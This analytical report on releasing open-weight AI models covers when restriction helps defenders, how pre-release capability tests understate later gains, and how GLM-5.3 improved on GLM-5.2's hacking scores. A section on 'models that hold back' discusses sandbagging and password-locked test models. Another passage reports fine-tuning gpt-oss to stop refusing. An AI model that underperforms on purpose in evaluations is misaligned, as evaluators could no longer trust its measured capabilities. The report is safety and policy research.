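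Users fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, can look for other ways to get the capability if the laboratory restricts its model. They might steal weights, train a student model on a hosted one, or wait for a foreign release. Defenders spread across many organisations can also look for substitutes, often with less money. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

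Commey assumes that two groups, sophisticated adversaries and defenders, each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time until they do. The rate is $\lambda_S$ for the adversaries and $\lambda_D$ for the defenders, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. The baseline rates are illustrative assumptions of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, which give average waits of about 12.6 and 17 months.

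If a group finds a substitute at time $T$ and the discount rate is $\rho$, the discounted time for which it has the capability is $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$. Averaging over all possible values of $T$ gives

$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda + \rho)}$$

This rises with $\lambda$, so under restriction, sophisticated adversaries get more discounted time with the capability than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. At Commey's baseline, with $\rho = 0.35$, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90.

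An incident in July 2026 shows how restriction can slow defenders down. An autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the team finished the work by running its own copy of GLM 5.2, an open model.

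None of this means that release is better than restriction. Over a horizon of $t$ years, releasing a model of usefulness $q$ adds an expected $qe^{-\lambda t}$ to a group's capability, because $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year at the baseline rates, release adds 39% of the model's usefulness to sophisticated adversaries, 50% to defenders, and nearly 100% to opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any substitutes. Unskilled attackers may therefore gain the most from open release. If defenders have better access to substitutes than adversaries do, restriction holds adversaries back more, as intended. In one of Commey's examples, where the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'.

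In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey finds the rate of adversary substitution at which open release overtakes controlled access:

$$\lambda_S^* = \rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the net harm from release if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the harm they would do with immediate access. If $\theta$ is 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if adversaries would need less than about eleven months on average to find a substitute without it. If $\theta$ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. If $\theta$ is zero or less, release is always better.

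In the full version, where a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm, no option is best for all inputs. At the baseline, a 1.72-year defender-first window narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards, but Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, safeguarded open release came first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when they were widened.

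Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and at a steady rate, which rules out a shock that affects every group at once. Post-training enhancements can break this assumption, because a published technique that works on older open models may turn several inadequate models into adequate substitutes on the same day. A developer that knows about the technique beforehand learns how capable its own model could become and that withholding the model may soon achieve much less.

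### How long a head start defenders need

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose defenders deploy at a rate $\mu$, adversaries find substitutes at a rate $\lambda$, and the window lasts for a time $\tau$. The chance density of deployment at time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}$, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives Commey's formula:

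$$\int_0^\tau \mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

With a 14-day window, adversaries at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders who need a month on average ($\mu = 12$), the chance of success is about 36%. Commey's own baseline for defenders is much slower, at 2.5 a year, or nearly five months on average.

| Length of window | Defenders need one month on average | Defenders need nearly five months on average |
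| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 36% | 9% |
| 30 days | 61% | 18% |
| 90 days | 89% | 42% |
| No limit | 93% | 72% |

Over two weeks, the adversaries' speed hardly matters. If they never found substitutes, the 36% chance of success would rise only to 37%, and if they found them at a rate of three a year, it would fall to 35%. A two-week window fails mainly because defenders run out of time. Over a long window, the adversaries' speed limits the chance of success, which can never exceed $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. Commey gives an extreme case in which defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at 4 a year. A one-year window then works 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing.

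The formula describes one representative deployment, so it doesn't give the share of vulnerable organisations that end up protected. It also allows some defenders to finish on the first day, but if every patch needs at least three weeks of testing, no defender can finish within a 14-day window, whatever the average.

Late discovery can also leave defenders with no head start on some flaws. Defenders can only search for weaknesses with the techniques they have, so if someone finds a better harness after the weights are public, attackers can use it to find flaws that the defenders missed. Telling defenders about the technique at the start of the window gives them the whole period to use it.

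*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much longer best window by modelling the race in more detail. In each weekly round, the defender can detect a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it, after which users gradually install it. The attacker has fewer steps and can also work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw. When both sides get better models at the same time, attacks become more frequent, because the attacker finishes sooner but users don't install patches any faster. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender hardly better off. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers still have its predecessor, the frequency falls to 0.26.

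For that release, the formal model's best window is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, if there are two vulnerabilities to fix, and half as long if there is one. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. But in this formal model, attackers can't get the new capability until the developer releases it. At Commey's baseline rate, they would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, so the calculated benefit of such a long window is probably too high.

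The same reasoning applies to a technique published after the weights are released. Attackers and defenders receive it on the same day, and simultaneous access favours attackers in Landolt and colleagues' calculations.

### Why a software deadline is different

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a software flaw should be kept secret. A public body sets the period of secrecy, and the software's vendor decides when to release a patch. If the body discloses the flaw immediately, attackers learn of it before customers have a fix, but without a deadline the vendor has less reason to hurry. The best deadline therefore falls between immediate disclosure and indefinite secrecy. Landolt and colleagues describe 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, as the industry norm.

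The deadline works by changing the vendor's behaviour, but in Commey's formula $\mu$ does not depend on the length of the window. If an announced release date makes defenders work faster, the 36% in the example is too low. However, a deadline puts direct pressure on a single vendor, who wrote the software and can fix it. A model release may require work from thousands of maintainers who had no say in the date and may not have been among the selected defenders.

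The larger difference is that a software patch removes the flaw from every copy that installs it, while published weights cannot be patched this way because users can keep the old version. Defenders can only repair the things an attacker might use the model against. That can work for software flaws, but it works much less well for social habits such as trusting a familiar voice.

A software flaw also stays fixed once users have installed the patch. An open model can find new flaws for as long as people use it, and each enhancement may reveal some that earlier searches missed. The developer would need a new defender-first window for each technique, but it can delay the release of the weights only once. After that, defenders get a head start only if the people who discover a technique tell them before publishing it.

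Copying the usual software disclosure deadline is therefore a mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who replicated OpenAI's GPT-2. He criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because software disclosure delays often last only about one. A month may suit a vendor with one flaw to patch, but that is weak evidence of how long society needs to prepare for a new kind of model.

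### What nobody has measured

Commey names six unmeasured quantities. Two are how long sophisticated adversaries and different kinds of defenders take to find an adequate substitute. UK AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks isn't a measure of either, because a model can match another's test score without giving a particular group a capability it can use. The third is how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

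The others are how much harm comes from attackers enabled only by a public release, how much extra protection broad participation produces, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. Commey's results also depend heavily on the benefits assigned to each policy, and the order of those benefits is an assumption.

The only real figure Landolt and colleagues had was the software sector's average time to fix a known flaw, 63 days. They found no public data on what delay costs a developer, so they chose a value within the range where the decision was not obvious. They asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate, from benchmark results, the chance that each side completes a step in a given week. A defender-first window was the best option in 80% to 95% of the runs in which they varied these estimates, but those runs tested only the uncertainty among the simulated experts.

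The defenders' deployment rate is probably the easiest of these numbers to obtain. A developer that gives security teams early access could record when each team received the model, when that team shipped a fix and how many users had installed the fix by the release date. As Commey notes, without such records nobody can distinguish a real head start from privileged access that never led to protection.

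## What tests before release can and cannot find

Early knowledge is much more useful when tests reliably detect real dangers. If the danger comes from something people will do to a model later, testers have to do the same thing, or something equally effective, while the weights are still private. Researchers have been trying this since 2023. They can now measure fairly well how much known techniques add to a particular model's capabilities, but they can't put a limit on how much later techniques will add.

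### Early estimates of headroom

Techniques help with different tasks, and five extra points on a mathematics test may be a bigger achievement than five on a reading test. In its 2023 survey, Epoch AI therefore translated each gain into the extra training that would have produced it. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ performs as well with some technique as a similar model, trained with a larger amount $C'$, performs without it. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is then

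$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, for example, fine-tuned a language model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The model then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

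Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. But each number applies only to particular tests. Twenty times as much training would improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. In the most extreme case, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times as much training on tests of following instructions, but did not help on many other language tests. Epoch AI also relied on other people's published results instead of running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate.

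In March 2024, METR built agents on several versions of GPT-4 and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or writing a simple web service. With the same basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 version 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR then improved the agent's prompts and tools and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the extra 8 points were not statistically significant.

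OpenAI's own post-training had therefore added about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has competently fine-tuned it as an agent. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's servers, and it didn't test especially dangerous tasks, for which OpenAI may have done less to optimise the model. METR still expected that there was room for substantial improvement.

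A later paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), supports the first half of this result by comparing models before and after post-training. A raw model trained with more computation sometimes scores lower than one trained with less. The best scores after post-training rise much more consistently with training computation, and the gap between raw and post-trained scores depends on the task. A low score from a raw model is therefore poor evidence that the model is weak.

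The second half is less certain. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open coding model that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They limited themselves to the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and had no help from a stronger model. Within those limits, they raised the model's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The exercises came from a competition for high-school students and the test set had only 36 of them, so the result is weak evidence about serious attacks. But it does show that a competent developer can release a model that others can still improve with little compute.

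### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much more expensive test in 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, although anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

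They imagined an adversary who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch, but who had strong technical skills, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing. OpenAI's researchers played this adversary, using the company's own training software. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours on an H100. That is about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours the company used to train the model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At the same price, the computing in Wei and colleagues' budget would have cost $16.

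The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy also covers whether a model could speed up AI research, but they left out that category because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and a little more fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

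They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model. For biology, they also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level in both domains. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
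| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly worse | Not compared |
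| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The one-point lead over o3 probably means little, because o3 leads on that test in OpenAI's model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss rather than the near-final one in the study.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On the long-answer test, the released version refused and scored zero, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in lab protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues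 concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

OpenAI had also removed about half of several biology datasets before pre-training, but gpt-oss did no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. The researchers took this to suggest that filtering had offered no easy protection, and that an attacker might gain little by training the model on the removed material. Casper and colleagues point to other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They suspect that the results depend on the details of the filtering, which developers often don't publish.

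In cybersecurity, fine-tuning achieved very little. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing the web helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The researchers also tried training it on another model's successful attempts, and scaffolding that generated several actions at each step and had the model choose one, but none of this added more than four points.

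METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before release and made 17 recommendations, limited to those OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted nine. METR was satisfied with how OpenAI handled five of its six urgent requests. On the sixth, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" capability in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore examine how capable the fine-tuned model was, but not how close it came to those thresholds.

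Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was simple, although other researchers had improved results by letting an agent hand tasks to subagents. They did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

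### Why such a test can't cover later techniques

The study's title describes a worst case, but OpenAI says in its model card that the hacking scores are likely lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Both descriptions can be right only if the worst case is limited to the methods available at a particular time. The study estimates what a skilled team could get from gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but anyone who kept a copy of the model can now try the methods of late 2026.

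One reason to expect later gains in cybersecurity is that most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, used its tools incorrectly, and gave up too early on promising approaches. The researchers thought this explained why more training on hacking hadn't helped. Developers have since worked hard on these weaknesses by training agents end to end inside their harnesses. Someone who applied those methods to gpt-oss might get more from it than OpenAI could in 2025. How much more is unknown, because a model of that size may have reached its limits.

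*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains when a test gives an upper limit on risk. It describes the tester as replacing the feared adversary with a team at least as capable. If the model and everything around it stay the same, the team's relative capability depends mostly on labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack, and are probably more skilled. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can read the methods it publishes, just as the terrorists can.

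This reasoning fails once techniques improve after the test. Redwood Research argues that a developer "probably cannot produce a bounding adversary" for the entire machine learning research community. The developer can forecast the improvements or repeat the test as new techniques appear. Repeating the test works well with hosted access, but the developer cannot withdraw an openly released model after a bad result, so it has to rely on a forecast to limit the risk of the release itself.

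Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but can't show it to be safe. This is arguably too strong for a hosted model, since a capable team that keeps retesting it can say a good deal about what a particular group could do in the near future, but it is hard to dispute for a model that people will keep modifying for years.

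### When testers miss what already works

A test can understate what a model can do with existing techniques, often because testers give the model too little computation or let it use extra computation in the wrong way. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% on a 2025 mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest. Wallace and colleagues used the highest setting throughout.

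They also had the biology model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve its performance. Voting helps only if the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With more votes, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win. But a user who can check each answer has a $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, chance of getting at least one right answer in ten attempts. The result is therefore evidence against voting on those questions, but little evidence about other uses of extra computation.

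*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that if scores stop rising with extra computation, either the model has reached its limit or the design of the test is holding it back. The paper recommends reporting capability over a wide range of computation budgets, along with the rules under which the model worked. A score at one budget can hide a large difference between two models that appears only at larger ones.

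The choice of scaffold can matter just as much. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran open coding models in four scaffolds and measured how many real software problems each could fix on its first try. Three of the models were fine-tuned versions of the same one, Qwen3-32B:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, before this fine-tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
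| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

SWE-Lego's fine-tuning nearly doubles the model's ability when it is tested with OpenHands, but a tester who used only OpenCode would conclude that the fine-tuning had more than halved it. The model does worse in OpenCode simply because SWE-Lego writes its commands in a format that OpenCode can't read. An attacker who noticed this could fix it. OpenAI likewise warns that gpt-oss needs its own message format to perform at its best.

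Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes most of this variation, because a model learns the patterns of the scaffold it trained in, especially ways of planning. The original model's score does vary less in percentage points, but it falls by 72% from the best scaffold to the worst, compared with 51% for SERA. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the whole explanation.

They also found that two models scored about two points higher when they wrote a plan before starting. Plans written by a stronger model helped considerably more. An attacker could perhaps get a harmless-looking plan from a hosted model and have an open model carry it out. Wallace and colleagues mention that combining gpt-oss with other models might have raised its scores further.

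Testers who report only a score leave out much of what a reader needs to interpret it. According to *Frontier Lag*, a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

### Models that hold back

A model may also perform below its ability in a test. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this sandbagging and notes that researchers have observed it in experiments. A model can score low without deliberately concealing its ability, for example because it has learned to avoid harmful tasks or because it imitates how a person would approach a problem when another approach would suit it better.

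Redwood Research expects ordinary helpfulness training to remove most of these habits, as long as they also appear during that training. A model that underperformed only on a few strategically important tasks would be much harder to correct. Redwood doubted that the models of the time could reliably underperform so selectively, but expected the problem to grow as models became more capable.

Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself is a stronger check, because holding back earns less reward and so training discourages it. This can still fail if the model never tries its best strategy, since training can't reinforce what the model doesn't do. It can also fail if the model does its best in training but holds back on the final test. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on easier hacking challenges and tested it on professional ones, so the model could in principle have held back on the test. But its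 muddled commands and missed time limits look much more like incompetence than holding back.

Researchers can test whether elicitation would work on a model that hides its abilities by training one to do so. For example, they can train a model to perform badly unless its input contains a password, then check whether testers without the password can recover the ability. Success is encouraging, but a model that had learned to hide an ability by itself might hide it differently. The method also can't reveal abilities that nobody has ever seen the model use.

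If OpenAI's researchers can't bring out a hidden ability in an open model, a criminal with a copy of the weights will probably fail too, at first. But a developer may have only a few weeks to look before the release, while the people who download the model have years.

### Choosing whom to imitate

The severity of a worst-case test depends on the adversary the testers assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse an open model, all of whom gain access at once when it is released. Ordinary users run it as it is and copy published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced groups have data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

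Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that most describe their adversaries vaguely, as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, or not at all. Magic, an American coding company, is unusually specific and describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars on computing. Major developers of open models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had published very little on the subject by early 2026, although their releases are the hardest to correct afterwards.

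Vague descriptions leave testers to make choices that can decide the result, such as how many attempts to allow. A model that usually fails on its first try may still succeed at least once in a hundred tries. The realistic number depends on the attacker's target as well as their patience. Wei and colleagues contrast a program that an attacker can copy and attack privately, as often as they like, with a login page that locks the account after several failures.

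For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They fitted their results to the curve

$$\text{success after } k \text{ attempts} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for the fact that later attempts often repeat earlier mistakes. The answer was 367. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate extends the curve well beyond the researchers' own trials, so the true number could be quite different.

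The gpt-oss study assumed a well-funded, skilled adversary, but METR points to a case that OpenAI excluded. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for its own legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then develop further. No single malicious actor would need the money or expertise for the whole process. To test for this, evaluators would have to anticipate the combined work of several unconnected people, most of whom intend no harm.

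### Forecasts and safety margins

The compute-equivalent gain offers a simple way to calculate the safety buffer that Epoch AI recommended. If a model used an amount of training computation $C$, and similar models without enhancements become dangerous at $D$, the developer would publish the model only if

$$C \times G < D$$

where $G$ is the gain it expects from later techniques. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that puts the effect of elicitation at between five and twenty times the training computation. This resembles the figures in Epoch AI's survey, which come from techniques that existed by 2023 and mostly had nothing to do with dangerous tasks.

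The uncertainty grows quickly when people combine techniques. If four techniques each have a gain of 5 and don't interfere, their combined gain is $5^4$, or 625. If they all fix the same weakness, the combined gain may be little more than 5. Epoch AI's researchers said they did not know how much a combination could add, or how the gains change as models grow.

Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tried to extend the survey to forecast how these gains grow over time. They describe their results as "very rough estimates" and conclude that the existing data is insufficient. They recommend running experiments on how well techniques combine, and measuring dangerous capabilities directly instead of averaging results across ordinary tests.

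Developers can also look at what people have already achieved with comparable models. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the score that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of training computation. A developer whose model scores well below that has reason to expect others to improve it. But the estimate depends on techniques people have already used, so it will be too low if someone finds a much better one.

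Elicitation can serve as a forecast, because what takes experts great effort today may become routine later. The AI Security Institute considers this promising but still treats it as a subject for research.

METR has made at least one forecast that it could later check. After evaluating GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating independently. A few months later, METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk, which was consistent with the forecast, and the improvement was in line with the existing trend. The new model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. This is modest support for short-term forecasts about one company's models, made with the company's help, but it is much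 weaker evidence about what thousands of strangers might do with a set of weights over several years.

Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower. A small margin may not cover the techniques that arrive after release, but a large one produces more false alarms. A developer that allowed for a gain of 625 would hold back many models that nobody could have made dangerous.

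## Capability gains found after the weights were public

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Fifty-nine days later it announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model but is far better at programming and hacking. It is usually hard to measure how much later training can improve a released model, because its successor tends to differ in pre-training too, but in this case only the later training changed. A safety margin for GLM-5.2 would have had to be large to allow for these gains.

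### What testers found in GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

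One of the tests was *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into an attack. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with all of V8's usual defences on. The model receives the flawed version and the patch that fixed it, and can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw. The easiest flag is for running the faulty part of the code, and the hardest is for making the program run any code the attacker chooses. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

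GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Its low score was therefore probably due to a lack of skill. Fewer refusals explain part of gpt-oss's gain in biology, but they are unlikely to fully explain later gains on ExploitBench.

CAISI tested the model as published, in a standard scaffold and with a limit of 300 messages per ExploitBench task. It did not estimate how much further training could improve the model. At release, Z.ai reported programming results but, as CAISI noted, none on hacking benchmarks. The model's reported score on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, was half of Opus 4.8's, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*.

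### The same base model two months later

In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that "every gain comes from post-training". The card gives scores for both models:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete a harder set of such tasks | 4.6% | 28.3% |
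| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known V8 flaws into attacks, with a score for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Turn known flaws into complete, working attacks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same, with more time | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 averaged about four of the 16 flags, and GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model, averaged nearly nine. CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 lagged well behind the best closed models was correct in July. By mid-August, GLM-5.3's score on this test was close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for one of those models, Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

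An average number of flags doesn't show how many attacks a model completed. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's table but didn't use any flaw to run arbitrary code when the American and British AI institutes tested it in July. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it counts only working attacks. It gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model must use it to steal a secret from a protected part of the system. The main results are for software with its standard defences switched off. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, so the 105 tasks don't translate into 105 attacks on well-protected computers.

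Differences in how people ran the tests explain only a little of the improvement. CAISI and Z.ai tested the same GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with different software, and their scores differed by three points, a tenth of the gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harness probably explains more of the gain. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results for zai-org/GLM-5.2* lists 81.0% for the model in the Terminus-2 harness and 82.7% in Claude Code. Z.ai's table appears to compare the Terminus-2 score with a Claude Code score for GLM-5.3, so the gain in the same harness was closer to 5.5 points than 7.2.

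The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis also scored GLM-5.3 higher than GLM-5.2, at 60 versus 53 on its combined index of nine tests. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' output on professional work in fields such as law and finance, the rating rose from 1508 to 1769. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale from chess, GLM-5.3 would win about 82% of direct comparisons with its predecessor.

### Why a test in June would have missed it

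The easier tests gave little sign of headroom. GLM-5.2 already solved 81% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, so there was hardly room for its score to rise. Odds of success allow a fairer comparison. If a model's success rate goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, its odds grow by a factor of

$$\frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}$$

This is about 1.8 for Terminal-Bench 2.1, 8.2 for Terminal-Bench 3.0, 1.6 for CyberGym, and 4.0 for the two-hour version of ExploitGym on the 869 tasks that Z.ai used. The extra training helped most on the tasks that GLM-5.2 could hardly ever do, so a test that the model nearly passed would have been a poor way to look for headroom.

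More time would not have revealed the gain either. With six hours instead of two, GLM-5.2 solved ten more ExploitGym tasks, whereas the new training added 76 at the two-hour limit. It is less clear whether repeated attempts at each task would have revealed it. As Li and Liu's formula implies, reinforcement learning can turn rare successes into frequent ones, so GLM-5.2 may already have been able to solve some of the 105 tasks once in a hundred attempts. Z.ai's ExploitGym scores come from one attempt per task, so they don't show whether it could.

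Z.ai was also surprised. Its model card reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. According to The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of Z.ai's launch post, the company had added training examples of finding flaws, hoping to improve detection. Detection did improve, but the ability to build attacks improved much more. Z.ai underestimated this result even though it had trained the base model, chosen the new data and designed the rewards. If a regulator had asked Z.ai in June how dangerous others could make GLM-5.2, even an honest estimate would probably have been too low.

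Z.ai already knew the method in June. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the new training as a scaled-up version of the method behind GLM-5.2, with more numerous and varied tasks, and The AI Wire reports that the scaling took about a month. Z.ai learned the size of the effect only after releasing GLM-5.2. It could have found out earlier by holding the model back and continuing to train it, which would have delayed the release by a month or more. Even then, it wouldn't have known how much further the stronger version could improve. A developer's own training records may provide a more practical warning sign. If scores on dangerous tasks are still rising steeply when post-training stops, somebody who continues it will probably raise them further.

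### A second case, with a less certain comparison

DeepSeek improved its V4 models in a similar way in the summer of 2026. In April, it had published previews of a large model, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. The official V4-Flash came out at the end of July with the same structure and size, but DeepSeek had retrained it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026). The official V4-Pro followed in August.

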